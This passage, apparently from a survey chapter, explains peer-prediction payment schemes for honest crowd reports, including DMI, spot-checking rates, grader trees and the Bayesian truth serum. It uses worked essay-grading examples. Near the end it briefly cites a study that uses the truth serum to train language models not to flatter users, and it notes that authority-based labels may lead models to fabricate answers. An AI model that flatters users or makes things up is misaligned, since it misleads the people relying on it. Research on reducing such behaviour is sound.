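For the 80 per cent graders, the determinant ad − bc is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09, exactly half of Dasgupta and Ghosh's score. The same relation holds for any pair of workers when there are two possible answers. Squaring the determinant removes the minus sign, so Nora is no longer penalized for honesty when Paul reverses his grades. It also doubles the number of tasks needed from two to four, because the requester estimates the square by multiplying two separate estimates of the determinant, each of which takes two tasks.

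With C possible answers, the method needs 2C tasks. The requester splits them into two groups, counts how often each pair of answers occurs in each group, and multiplies the determinants of the two tables of counts. She needs no prior knowledge of the workers. A follow-up, *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021), also tightens the definition of dominant truthfulness to rule out a flat fee, by requiring that an honest report pay strictly more than an uninformative one when the others are honest.

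Aznag and colleagues worked out the least variable way to pay for DMI with two answers and four tasks. They multiply the measure by 16, so that its maximum is 1, and pay both workers as follows:

| What the four pairs of reports look like | Payment |
|---|---|
| Both say "good" on two tasks and both say "bad" on the other two | 8/3 |
| They disagree on all four, with each saying "good" twice | 8/3 |
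| Each of the four possible combinations occurs once | −4/3 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The 80 per cent graders earn 0.13 on average for a set of four tasks, and they earn nothing about 84 per cent of the time.

Aznag and colleagues also prove that no scheme can achieve this kind of guarantee with three tasks or fewer, except by giving everyone an average payment of zero. For two answers, the argument is as follows:

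1. The average payment from k tasks is a polynomial of degree at most k in the probabilities of the report pairs, because the probability of any particular set of k reports is a product of k such numbers.
2. It must be zero whenever the reports are independent, which is when ad − bc = 0. So it must contain ad − bc as a factor.
3. It can never be negative, since a worker could always ignore her signal and get zero. A single factor of ad − bc would change sign, so the polynomial must contain its square.
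4. That square already has degree four.

With four or five tasks and two answers, DMI is therefore the only choice, though its payments can be scaled up or down. With six tasks there are others, including one from Aznag and colleagues that pays somewhat more than DMI when one answer is more common than the other.

Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, extended the result to longer scales. With n possible answers for each worker, 2n tasks are necessary and sufficient, so a five-star scale needs ten tasks. Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism needs fewer because it assumes that honest workers' answers are positively related and offers a weaker guarantee.

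Kong also found that the workers must have the same number of answers to choose from. If Nora gives one to five stars and Paul says only "liked" or "disliked", any scheme with a fixed number of tasks and these guarantees must pay Nora zero on average. The proof first shows that a worker's average payment must be zero if she never uses one of her possible answers. Since Paul has only two answers, any relationship between his reports and Nora's could also arise if Nora used just two of her five answers and then scrambled them at random. Using just two answers would earn her zero on average, and scrambling them can't raise that.

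DMI's guarantee also comes with low pay for honest workers when answers are hard to tell apart. In the three-grade example the determinant is 0.002, so honest graders would earn about 0.3 per cent of what they would earn if they always agreed and used the grades equally often. Correlated agreement would pay them 42 per cent of the corresponding maximum. If the middle grade's row in the table were a linear combination of the other two rows, DMI would pay nothing, however much the graders' reports had in common.

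A payment rule can avoid these limits by guarding against fewer kinds of lie. Kong gives a four-task rule that works for any number of answers, even unequal ones, and pays the sum of the squared differences from chance. It discourages workers from relabelling their answers or ignoring their signals, but not from merging grades. In the three-grade example, Nora could raise her average payment from 0.046 to 0.059 by writing "poor" for every "fair" essay, even if Paul stayed honest.

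Another approach is to let the number of tasks vary. In a scheme by Aznag and colleagues, Nora keeps receiving tasks until she repeats the answer she gave on the first one. She earns 1 if Paul's answers on the first and last tasks match, and loses 1 if his answers on the first and second tasks match. If her grades mean something, Paul's answers should match more often on essays that she graded alike. For the 80 per cent graders, his answers match 56 per cent of the time on the first and last tasks and 50 per cent of the time on the first and second. With n possible answers, the scheme takes n + 1 tasks on average. Aznag and colleagues found a faster version that needs only three, but its payment can grow with the number of tasks, so a worker could profit by putting off repeating her first answer.

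Surrogate scoring rules, developed by Yang Liu, Juntao Wang and Yiling Chen, treat a peer's report as a noisy copy of the truth and correct a proper scoring rule for the noise. If the peer is right 80 per cent of the time on both good and bad essays, the requester scores a forecast as 4/3 times the score it would get if the peer's answer were true, minus 1/3 times the score it would get if that answer were false. On average, the forecaster earns what she would have if the requester had known the truth. But the requester must estimate the peer's error rates from the reports, and Kong lists this among the approaches whose guarantees assume an unlimited number of tasks.

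### When workers can tell the tasks apart

All these schemes compare workers' answers on a shared task with their answers across different tasks, so answers that vary together for any reason will look like real agreement. Suppose Nora and Paul receive the same four essays in the same order, and both write "good, bad, good, bad" without reading them. Under the DMI table above, they earn 8/3 every time, about twenty times what honest graders average. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, they always match on a shared essay and match on a third of the pairs of different essays, so they score 0.67 instead of 0.18.

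The theorems exclude this by assuming that each worker applies the same reporting rule to every task. For mechanisms like correlated agreement, Shnayder and colleagues show that this assumption involves no loss of generality if the requester shuffles the tasks separately for each worker, because varying one's strategy from task to task then earns the same as using the average of those strategies throughout. Shuffling also reduces the average payment for the "good, bad, good, bad" pattern to zero under DMI.

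A worker who sees a whole batch before answering can also adjust her answers across it, for example by never failing more than half of the essays. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, showed that such strategies do not beat honesty under DMI as long as the other workers treat each task in the same way, so truthful reporting remains an equilibrium. If the others also adjust their answers across the batch, honesty may no longer be the best reply, and DMI is no longer dominantly truthful or informed truthful.

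It is harder to meet the assumption that a worker learns only one thing about each task and can report all of it on the form. Suppose a quiz asks which state is closest to each of many places, and "Florida" makes up 5 per cent of all the answers and "Maine" 2 per cent. On the question about Africa, 70 per cent of workers say Florida and 10 per cent say Maine. An expert who knows that Maine is correct still has a higher expected score for "Florida" (0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65) than for "Maine" (0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08). Subtracting chance agreement corrects for an answer's popularity across the quiz, but not for a mistake that most people make on one question.

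This does not contradict information monotonicity. The expert knows both that the answer is Maine and that most people will say Florida, and the theorem guarantees only that reporting everything she knows would pay best. She can name only one state, so either answer leaves out part of what she knows, and the theorem does not imply that the true answer pays more. The essay graders have the same problem, since a student who has judged an essay's quality has also seen its writing. If her classmates report on the writing, she scores 0.32 by doing the same, while honest quality grades score 0.08 even when everyone gives them.

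## Cheap shared signals, and checking a few answers

Students can agree even more easily on an essay's length than on its writing. Suppose Nora and Paul, who judge quality correctly 80 per cent of the time when they try, instead call every long essay "good" and every short one "bad". Their grades always match on a shared essay and, since half the essays are long, match half the time on different ones. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment subtracts this chance agreement, so each scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.18 if both grade carefully and honestly.

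Shuffling the essays does not help, because an essay's length stays the same wherever it appears in the pile. Nor does it matter that length has nothing to do with quality here. If Paul grades by length, Nora's honest grades match his half the time on every essay, so she scores zero. Grading by length is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays nearly three times as much as honesty before counting the effort saved. The other payments based on agreement have the same problem:

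| Average payment | Both grade honestly | Both grade by length |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.68 | 1 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's score | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Mutual information, total-variation version | 0.36 | 1 |
| Mutual information, Shannon's version | 0.066 | 0.693 |
| DMI, scaled to a maximum of 1 | 0.13 | 1 |

Each figure in the last column is the highest that two-answer grading allows. These formulas measure how closely two sets of reports are related, and workers who all report the same cue produce identical sets. With n equally common answers, they score 1 − 1/n under the chance-corrected payment, which is 0.8 on a five-point scale. Honest graders can reach that score only if they never disagree. Workers can make a suitable cue out of almost anything. Gao and colleagues note that workers who see the same description of an item could compute a number from it and use that number to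 pick an answer, so that every answer comes up equally often.

### Two impossibility theorems

Gao and colleagues proved that no cleverer formula removes the problem. Their argument has three premises:

1. The requester does not know how the workers' signals are distributed. Gao and colleagues call a mechanism universal if it runs without that knowledge and with any number of workers from three upwards.
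2. Payments depend only on the workers' reports.
3. Workers can observe at least two signals that the mechanism could elicit, meaning that for each one there is an equilibrium in which everybody reports it honestly. The requester wants only one of them.

One equilibrium Pareto dominates another if it leaves no worker worse off and at least one better off. The first theorem is that, for every universal mechanism, there is a situation in which the truthful equilibrium does not Pareto dominate the alternatives. The proof swaps the two signals:

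1. Take two signals that the mechanism can elicit, A and B. Suppose they are unrelated, so that a worker who expects the others to report one of them gains nothing by looking at the other.
2. If both pay the same, or if some workers earn more from A and others from B, neither equilibrium dominates and the theorem holds.
3. Otherwise one of them, say A, pays better. Now imagine a requester who wants B. When everyone reports A, she receives the same reports as a requester who wanted A would, so she makes the same payments. Her workers do better by reporting A.

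Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's score, A could be an essay's length and B its quality. The requester would make the same payments whether she wanted to know which essays were long or which were good, and if she wanted to know which were good, she could not tell from the reports that workers were reporting length instead.

The second theorem covers the case where the wanted signal takes effort and the other is free. For every universal mechanism, there is then a situation in which another equilibrium leaves every worker better off than the truthful one. The proof needs only two signals with the same distribution. Suppose two students' impressions of an essay's handwriting agree 68 per cent of the time, as do their careful judgements of its quality. Reporting either signal then earns 0.18, but students who report on handwriting do not have to read the essay.

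Both theorems show only what can happen in some situations. If careful judgements of quality agreed more than any low-effort impression did, by enough to make up for the extra effort, honesty would be workers' best strategy. But a requester who does not know the distributions cannot tell whether this holds.

The journal version, *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth*, appeared in 2019, and Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) summarised it in an extended abstract with the same title. There they give a single, more cautious theorem: when the wanted signal takes extra effort, there is a situation in which the truthful equilibrium is not Pareto dominant. They also make the low-effort signal more realistic. It now carries some information about quality, as grammar does, but less than the wanted signal does, and workers agree on it more than on the wanted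 signal. In the 2016 model it was unrelated to quality and identical for everyone.

### Ways round the theorems

A requester can avoid the theorems' conclusions by making one of their premises false. The third premise is hard to make false, because she would have to give students essays whose only visible feature is the one she wants them to judge.

Kong and Schoenebeck relax the first assumption. They assume that workers with more effort or expertise know what those with less believe. A student who has judged an essay's quality can also say how well written it looked, but one who has only skimmed the writing cannot say much about the quality. The two signals are therefore no longer interchangeable, and the swap in the proof fails. Payment by level uses this difference between the signals.

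The second premise fails if the requester has information of her own. She may observe the low-effort signal herself and pay only for agreement that it does not explain. For instance, she could obtain the language model's answer that workers could have copied. Or she may have a trusted evaluator grade a few of the items.

### Whether honesty has to pay best

Another response is to accept the theorems but question whether they matter, since the truthful equilibrium still exists. If everyone else grades honestly, Nora scores 0.18 by grading honestly too and zero by grading by length. A requester might reasonably hope that students will do what she asked unless somebody organises them to do otherwise. Gao and colleagues concede in the extended abstract that a large class is unlikely to settle on one superficial feature, but they reply that students who each combine several, such as length, spelling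 and vocabulary, could still form similar impressions.

If enough students grade by length, the others have reason to join them. Suppose effort costs 0.06 per essay and a share s of Nora's possible partners grade by length. Honest work earns her 0.18(1 − s) − 0.06, and grading by length earns 0.5s, so grading by length pays more once s exceeds about 18 per cent. Honest grading therefore remains the better choice when only a few students grade by length, but once the whole class does, it becomes the better choice only if more than four-fifths of them switch at once.

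Pareto dominance does not capture this. It also does not guarantee honesty, because workers do not always find the equilibrium that pays them best, and it may not be necessary, because workers may stay honest even when honesty pays them less. It seems a sensible standard for students who grade together all term and can compare their marks, but it is less obviously needed for strangers who do ten tasks each and never hear from one another.

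### The minimum checking rate

A spot check compares a worker's report with a trusted evaluation, such as a teaching assistant's grade. In the simplest scheme, the requester checks each report with probability p. She pays according to the comparison if she checks, and a fixed amount W if she doesn't. Gao and colleagues call this scheme peer-insensitive because no other worker's report affects the payment. Two of these researchers had already used such a scheme in a large university course.

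Let H be the average reward for an honest, careful report on a checked task, L the most that a worker can expect there without effort, and c the effort cost. The worker compares

- honest work: pH + (1 − p)W − c
- no effort: pL + (1 − p)W.

The fixed payment cancels, so honest work pays at least as well when

p ≥ c / (H − L).

The minimum checking rate is the cost of effort divided by the gain in checked reward. It does not depend on the other workers, so effort and honesty are a worker's best strategy whatever the others do. This is a stronger guarantee than dominant truthfulness alone.

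Suppose the requester uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's score but compares Nora's grades with trusted evaluations, which are always right, instead of with Paul's grades. Nora matches the trusted evaluation on 80 per cent of checked essays and would match by chance on half, so she earns an average of 0.30 per checked essay. Grading by length earns nothing. If her effort costs 0.06 per essay, the requester must check 0.06/0.30 = 20 per cent of her reports. If the evaluations come from a teaching assistant who is right only 80 per cent of the time, she earns an average of 0.18 per checked essay and the requester must check a third.

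The required checking rate also rises if the low-effort signal is correlated with quality. A worker who reports a signal that is right 60 per cent of the time earns 0.10 on checked essays, so the requester must check 30 per cent of reports. If the signal is right 70 per cent of the time, she must check 60 per cent, and beyond 74 per cent no amount of checking is enough unless she raises the reward.

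Kong and Schoenebeck's essay example is worse because a single student's writing signal matches the true quality more often than her quality signal does. Even a student who has both signals does best to report the writing signal when they conflict. Checking would therefore lead all ten students to report on the writing, and the requester would lose the more accurate majority from ten quality reports. Raising the reward would not change this. Gao and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a worker who expects a check finds the signal the requester wants worth the effort of obtaining.

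Asking for a probability would help, because the second signal makes the forecast more accurate. A student should put the chance that the essay is good at about 87 per cent if both her signals are favourable, and at 55 per cent if only the writing looks good. A proper scoring rule that compares her forecast with the trusted evaluation would reward her for making that distinction.

### Why paying for agreement calls for more checks

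It seems wasteful to pay a fixed amount for unchecked reports when the requester could compare them with each other. But if she uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's score on the unchecked essays, she has to check more often, because she is then also paying students to grade by length. With perfect trusted evaluations and an effort cost of 0.06, students earn the following on average, net of effort:

| Share of reports checked | Everyone grades honestly | Everyone grades by length | One honest student, the rest by length |
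|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.12 | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| 20% | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 61% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Honesty becomes the better equilibrium for everyone at a checking rate of about 61 per cent, three times the rate needed with fixed pay. The condition is

p × (gain in checked reward) ≥ c + (1 − p) × (what the cue gains on unchecked tasks).

On unchecked essays, grading by length earns 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32 more than honest grading. The checking rate p must therefore satisfy 0.30p ≥ 0.06 + 0.32(1 − p), so it must be at least 0.38/0.62, or about 0.61. With fixed pay, the last term is zero. The requester could instead check often enough that grading by length is no longer an equilibrium. This requires a rate of 70 per cent, because a lone honest student among length graders loses the full 0.50 on each unchecked essay.

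Gao and colleagues' general theorem follows the same reasoning. It applies to peer-prediction mechanisms in which, if workers didn't mind effort and the requester checked nothing, reporting the cheap signal would be an equilibrium that Pareto dominates the truthful one. However much workers actually mind effort, combining such a mechanism with checks requires a certain checking rate to make honesty Pareto dominant. That rate is at least as high as the rate at which fixed pay with checks makes honesty a worker's best choice regardless of what others do. They showed that, when the cheap signal is uniformly distributed, the condition holds for mechanisms from twelve earlier papers, including output agreement, Dasgupta and Ghosh's score and several that also ask workers for predictions.

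The result depends on aiming for Pareto dominance. The first row of the table shows that, even without checks, each student does better by grading honestly than by grading by length if the others are honest, because grading by length would then earn zero. A requester who only needs a truthful equilibrium to exist can therefore do without checks here. With fixed pay, by contrast, nobody has a reason to work without checks.

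Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, object to the comparison because the theorem holds the size of the reward fixed. If the requester multiplies all rewards by ten, fixed pay needs checks on only 2 per cent of reports, so the minimum rate reflects the size of the reward as much as the scheme itself. The combined scheme would still need about 53 per cent, but multiplying only the checked reward by ten would reduce this to 11 per cent. Gao and colleagues did not count these payments as a cost, because they had course grades and virtual points in mind. Xu and colleagues also note that the theorem adds up payments task by task, which excludes tournaments, where workers compete for prizes.

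Their sharpest objection is that the theorem's condition comes close to assuming its conclusion. The condition requires that, when effort is no burden, workers earn more by all reporting the low-effort signal than by all reporting honestly. Payments for agreement can then only work against the checks. If workers who make no effort have no shared signal, they score zero under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, and honesty is already the better equilibrium without any checks. In simulations of this kind, Xu and colleagues found that peer prediction can replace a substantial amount of checking.

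They accept, however, that many real settings have signals that take little effort to observe. People who compare chatbot answers can judge how authoritative an answer sounds much more easily than whether it is true, and labels based on apparent authority may lead models to make things up. The criticism therefore limits the theorem to cases in which workers agree more on something superficial, but expert judgement is often such a case.

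### Checking the rarer grade more often

Gao and colleagues check every report at the same rate, but suggest letting the rate depend on what workers report. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) works out how to do this when there are two possible grades. A student earns a reward R if the requester checks the grade she gave and it matches the teaching assistant's, and nothing otherwise.

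Suppose 80 per cent of assignments are good, students and assistants are both right 90 per cent of the time, and the reward is 25 times the effort cost. An honest student matches the assistant 82 per cent of the time, while one who always writes "good" matches 74 per cent. Because the gap is only 8 percentage points, the requester must check half of all reports if every report is equally likely to be checked.

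A student who always writes "good" relies on the common grade. If the requester checks that grade less often, she reduces what the student can earn without reading. The best rates in this example are about 10 per cent for "good" and 29 per cent for "bad". A student then earns 0.075R on average, net of effort, whether she works honestly, always writes "good" or always writes "bad", so the incentive to work is just sufficient. In general, with P(g) the probability that a student's signal is g and P(g | g) the probability that a second grader sees g when the first does, the rates are

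- for "good": (c/R) / [P(bad | bad) − P(bad)]
- for "bad": (c/R) / [P(good | good) − P(good)].

When three students grade each assignment, the share of assignments the assistant has to check falls from 50 to 18 per cent. With ten students it is 23 per cent, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who wrote "bad". Zarkoob and colleagues proved that no other spot-checking scheme requires less work from the assistant while making honest work each student's best choice regardless of what the others do.

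Oddly, the requester sometimes has the assistant's grade for an assignment but does not use it to reward students who called that assignment good. Using it would make "good" a safer answer and force her to check more assignments overall. The scheme saves nothing when both grades are equally common, as in Nora's class. It also requires her to know how common each grade is and how accurate the graders are, while the universal mechanisms were meant to work without that information.

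### Where the trusted answers come from

A requester can have an evaluator grade some items after the workers have reported, or mix in questions whose answers she already knows, which platforms often call golden questions. Golden questions work only if workers cannot recognise them. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2017) points out that students grading each other's homework could compare the items they were assigned, notice which ones they all received and take care only over those. A teacher also cannot prepare golden questions before the homework is handed in, because the homework is what the students grade.

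Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied how to choose golden questions, whose answers are already known, for people who compare chatbot answers. Honest annotators often disagree about which answer is better, so a mismatch on an ordinary comparison is weak evidence about effort. They conclude that golden questions should have highly certain answers and look like the ordinary ones. In an experiment on Prolific, their questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than a standard survey check, in which an item tells people how to respond.

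They also found that adding golden questions helps more slowly than ordinary statistical theory predicts. In their model, the company pays a bonus to annotators who pass a test based on n such questions. The theory predicts that the test's errors shrink exponentially with n, but annotators adjust their effort to the test, and the corresponding rate is only 1/√(n log n).

A requester cannot learn everything about an annotator from questions with certain answers, because the annotator may recognise an obviously wrong answer and still judge close cases by tone. Kong and Schoenebeck think checks may be impossible where opinions of an essay's quality are very subjective, as they are for restaurant reviews.

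### A tree of graders

With a fixed checking rate, the supervisor's work grows in proportion to the number of workers. At a rate of 20 per cent, a teacher with a class of 1,000 must check 200 students. Assigning essays sensibly reduces her work, because one trusted grade can be used to check everyone who graded the same essay. If five students grade each essay, she can choose 200 essays such that each student graded exactly one of them. Grading 40 of these at random then gives every student a 20 per cent chance of being checked. In a class of 10,000, though, she would have to grade 400.

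De Alfaro and colleagues avoid this growth by having most workers answer to other workers:

1. The supervisor sits at the top of a tree, with a layer of workers below her, a larger layer below them, and so on.
2. Each worker has one task in common with the person above her, but does not know which.
3. If the two answers to that task differ, the worker below pays a penalty.

All the workers do ordinary grading, and the supervisor checks only the top layer. For example, if the teacher and each student above the bottom layer have five students directly below them, four layers contain 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 students, and the teacher grades five essays. A fifth layer would add 3,125 students without adding to the teacher's work.

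The supervisor is reliable, so students in the top layer of the tree do best to work carefully. Students in the second layer expect careful answers from those above them, so they do best to work carefully too, and the same reasoning applies to each layer below. With a large enough penalty, every equilibrium is therefore what de Alfaro and colleagues call truthful, meaning that each worker's error rate stays below a chosen threshold.

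The penalty does not have to grow as the tree gets deeper. Suppose each worker does k tasks, ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and m is the effort per task that a worker saves for each unit by which her error rate rises, measured at that threshold. The penalty must be at least

km / (1 − 2ε).

The denominator allows for mistakes by the person above. If she is wrong 20 per cent of the time on a two-answer task, one extra percentage point of error by the worker below raises the chance that they disagree by only 0.6 points. With five tasks and m = 1, the penalty must be at least 8.3, compared with 5 if an infallible supervisor checked everyone. This minimum is the same in every layer because workers in each layer keep their error rates below 20 per cent.

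Workers must know which layer they are in. Otherwise, each of the 780 students sees only a 1 in 156 chance that the teacher is directly above her, and if she expects everyone else to give the same fixed answer, she does better to give it too. De Alfaro and colleagues proved that telling workers their layer is enough and that, in a large crowd, giving them much less information is not. Workers do not need to know who is above them, and keeping this from them makes private deals harder.

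The tree also gives workers no incentive to report a cue that is unrelated to quality. Workers in the top layer gain nothing from using it on the supervisor's checks, so workers in the second layer gain nothing from copying it, and so on down the tree. This does not contradict Gao and colleagues' theorems, because the payments ultimately depend on trusted evaluations. But if the supervisor's checks reward the wrong signal, as they would in Kong and Schoenebeck's essay example, workers throughout the tree will learn to report that signal.

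Students in the lower layers have an incentive to grade carefully only if they believe the students above them do. If third-layer students suspect that the second layer grades by length, they have reason to do so too, and so does the fourth layer. De Alfaro and colleagues show that proficient workers still work carefully when some others are not proficient, as long as workers are proficient on average, but they assume that everyone is rational and expects others to be. Zarkoob and colleagues think this assumption is unrealistic in a classroom, where some students will almost surely make no effort, so they prefer to give every student some chance of being checked directly.

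For numerical grades, de Alfaro and colleagues set the penalty in proportion to the squared difference between a worker's grade and the grade given by the grader above her. Noise in the higher grader's grade adds the same expected penalty whatever the worker does, so it does not weaken the incentive. Bias matters more, because the worker can lower her penalty by biasing her grade in the same direction. The proof therefore assumes that biases average to zero across the workers. That assumption fails in a class where everyone gives long essays a few extra marks.

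## Asking workers to predict other workers' answers

In a peer-graded class where everyone gives long essays a few extra marks, a student who has noticed this could warn the teacher if the grading form asked. Similarly, a worker who knows that Maine is the US state closest to Africa could warn that many others will answer Florida. Workers who believe the answer is Florida can't give this warning, and few of them could predict how many people will answer Maine.

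A requester can use this difference by asking each worker for their own answer and for the share of other workers they expect to give each answer. The predictions provide a benchmark even when there is only one task, while multi-task schemes have to derive that benchmark from other tasks.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec of MIT published the best-known scheme of this kind, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. It gives each worker two scores:

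information score = ln(share of workers who gave her answer / average predicted share)

prediction score = Σ actual share × ln(her predicted share / actual share),

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. Her total is the information score plus α times the prediction score, and the requester chooses the weight α. The average is a geometric mean, which for n predictions is the nth root of their product.

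An answer has a positive information score if it turns out to be more common than workers predicted. Suppose the Africa question produces these figures:

| Answer | Share who gave it | Average prediction | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 70% | 80% | ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13 |
| Maine | 20% | 10% | ln(0.20/0.10) = ln 2 = 0.69 |
| Another state | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The chance-corrected payment favoured Florida because its benchmark was how often workers gave each answer across the whole quiz. When workers also predict each other's answers, the benchmark is how popular they expect an answer to be on that particular question, so a popular mistake earns nothing if everyone expected it to be that popular.

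The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. A worker who predicted shares of 97 per cent for Florida, 1 per cent for Maine and 2 per cent for the rest would score −0.53. If α is 1, the payments to the whole crowd add to zero, so the requester knows her budget in advance, but a careful crowd earns no more in total than a careless one. With a smaller α, honest and informative answers earn the crowd a positive total.

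### Why honesty pays

A worker has to choose her answer before she knows what the others have said. Suppose they are honest, there are a great many of them, and all the workers held the same beliefs before they looked. Let t be the true state of affairs. The share of workers who answer k is then p(k | t), and a worker with signal j predicts p(k | j). The information score for answering k is therefore the average, over the signals j that other workers hold, of

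ln[p(k | t) / p(k | j)] = ln[p(t | k, j) / p(t | j)].

The second form follows from Bayes' rule if workers' signals are independent given t. Its numerator is the probability that someone with signals k and j would assign to the true t, and its denominator does not depend on the worker's report. In effect, the requester uses the logarithmic rule to score a forecast of t that combines the worker's reported signal with a colleague's. That rule is proper, so the worker does best to report her true signal. The requester never has to learn t. Kong and Schoenebeck used this connection between accurate forecasts and Shannon's mutual information to simplify Prelec's proof.

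Under output agreement, the buyer who disliked a popular product did better by pretending to have liked it. The information score gives her a reason to be honest, since she expects to score 0.17 for answering "disliked" and −0.12 for "liked". A buyer who liked the product expects 0.02 for "liked" and −0.33 for "disliked".

The "true state of affairs" in the proof is whatever the workers' reports depend on, which may not be what the requester wants to know. If every student grades by length and predicts that all the others will too, the actual and predicted shares are both 100 per cent and everyone scores zero. Honest graders who are right 80 per cent of the time average an information score of 0.13, so the truth serum handles this cue better than any of the payments for agreement. It does not help with a noisy cue, because impressions of the handwriting that agree as often as careful judgements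 of quality would also average 0.13.

The proof requires workers to have shared beliefs beforehand, but the requester does not need to know what those beliefs are. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that if workers literally shared these beliefs, one worker's prediction would be enough, since any worker's answer and prediction together reveal what everyone believed beforehand. The same review considers the need for a large pool of workers a major drawback.

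### When there are only three workers

The requester cannot know how large the crowd must be, because that depends on workers' beliefs, which she does not know. For finite groups, Prelec gave a second formula that compares workers in pairs, leaves both members of the pair out of the averages, and smooths the observed shares to avoid zeros. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, showed how this formula can fail. In their example, recast here as product reviews, a product is good with probability 0.7, and buyers like a good product 80 per cent of the time and a bad one 10 per cent of the time. Two of the three buyers answer honestly. If the third buyer liked the product, she expects a total score of −0.45 for saying so and 0.30 for saying that she didn't.

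The smoothing causes the problem because leaving out two workers leaves only one, and the formula turns that worker's answer into a share of either one-third or two-thirds. A buyer who liked the product predicts that 76 per cent of others will like it too. Even when hers is the one answer left, the smoothed share of "liked" is only 67 per cent, so "liked" looks less popular than predicted.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the truth serum to train language models not to flatter their users. It applies Prelec's large-crowd formula to groups of 64 responses and keeps predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1, where the logarithm would give infinite penalties.

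Witkowski and Parkes changed the formula so that it works for any group of three or more, as long as there are only two possible answers. To pay Nora for her review:

1. The requester takes Paul's prediction y of the share who will say "liked".
2. She raises it if Nora says "liked" and lowers it if Nora says "disliked", in either case by the smaller of y and 1 − y.
3. She scores the adjusted prediction q against a third worker's answer, paying 2q − q² if that answer is "liked" and 1 − q² if it is "disliked".
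4. She adds the score that Nora's own prediction earns under the same rule.

The expected score under this quadratic rule falls with the squared distance between q and the true probability. Nora therefore wants q as close as possible to what she would believe if she knew both her own experience and Paul's. If she liked the product, that belief is higher than Paul's prediction, whatever he experienced, so raising his prediction brings it closer to that belief than lowering it by the same amount would. In the example where the original formula failed, Nora earns 0.79 for her answer if she is honest and 0.66 if she lies. Her total payment is never negative.

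Frongillo and colleagues also analysed this scheme for workers whose impressions are finer than the two permitted answers. They found that a bar between "low" and "high" can be an equilibrium only if a worker exactly at the bar thinks a peer is as likely to say "high" as she expects other peers to predict. In the bell-curve example from output agreement, only a bar at the average meets this condition. If the other workers use a different bar, a worker's best reply is a bar about 38 per cent as far from the average, whereas under output agreement it was twice as far. The students' standard would drift back to the average, so the teacher still could not ask for a different one.

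When a question has more than two possible answers, the requester must either assume more about workers' beliefs or make a payment depend on both a worker's answer and her prediction. Radanovic and Faltings (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, proved that no scheme can guarantee a truthful equilibrium from answers alone if the requester knows nothing about the workers' beliefs. Adding predictions does not solve this if the requester pays for the two reports separately, with neither payment depending on the other report. A scheme with separate payments becomes possible under a condition they call self-predicting, meaning that a worker who sees x must think a peer more likely to see x than she would have thought after seeing anything else. The unhappy buyer meets this condition because she estimates that 34 per cent of buyers are unhappy, while a happy buyer estimates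 22 per cent.

A year later, Radanovic and Faltings (2014), in *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals*, dropped the condition by making the payment for an answer depend on the prediction. Their scheme pays each worker for her prediction with a proper scoring rule, and subtracts 1 if she and a randomly chosen peer give the same answer but make predictions that differ by more than a set threshold. Suppose an expert writes "Florida" but honestly predicts that 20 per cent of workers will say Maine. A peer who believes the answer is Florida will predict a smaller share, and if the gap exceeds the threshold, the expert loses 1. She could instead predict what she expects such a peer to predict, but that would lower her prediction score.

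This method works with two or more workers and any number of possible answers. Workers' beliefs can differ, as long as those who see the same thing make more similar predictions than those who do not. However, the penalty does little to deter unusual lies, because it applies only when a peer gives the same answer, and a worker who falsely writes "Oregon" will seldom be matched with a peer who wrote it too.

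### Choosing an answer

The requester can use these formulas to set each worker's pay, but not to decide which answer to believe. For that, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more workers give than the crowd predicted, which is Maine in the Florida example.

Prelec and colleagues give the example of asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90 per cent if it were. People who know these figures but are unsure which case is real will predict that between 60 and 90 per cent say yes. The actual share is 60 per cent, below the average prediction, so "no" is surprisingly popular.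 Prelec and colleagues proved that when there are two possible answers and workers reason this way, the crowd always underestimates the votes for the correct answer, unless everybody votes for it.

Asking workers how confident they are is not a substitute. Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions with identical votes and identical confidence but opposite correct answers:

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
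|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No (correct) | Yes (correct) |

No method that sees only votes and confidence can get both right.

They tested the rule on 490 items. Students judged whether the largest city in each American state was its capital, workers on Mechanical Turk answered true-or-false trivia questions, dermatologists classified skin lesions as benign or malignant, and art professionals and students estimated the prices of modern artworks. Across all the items, the rule made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which they also recorded confidence, it made 35.8 per cent fewer errors than the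 majority and 24.2 per cent fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

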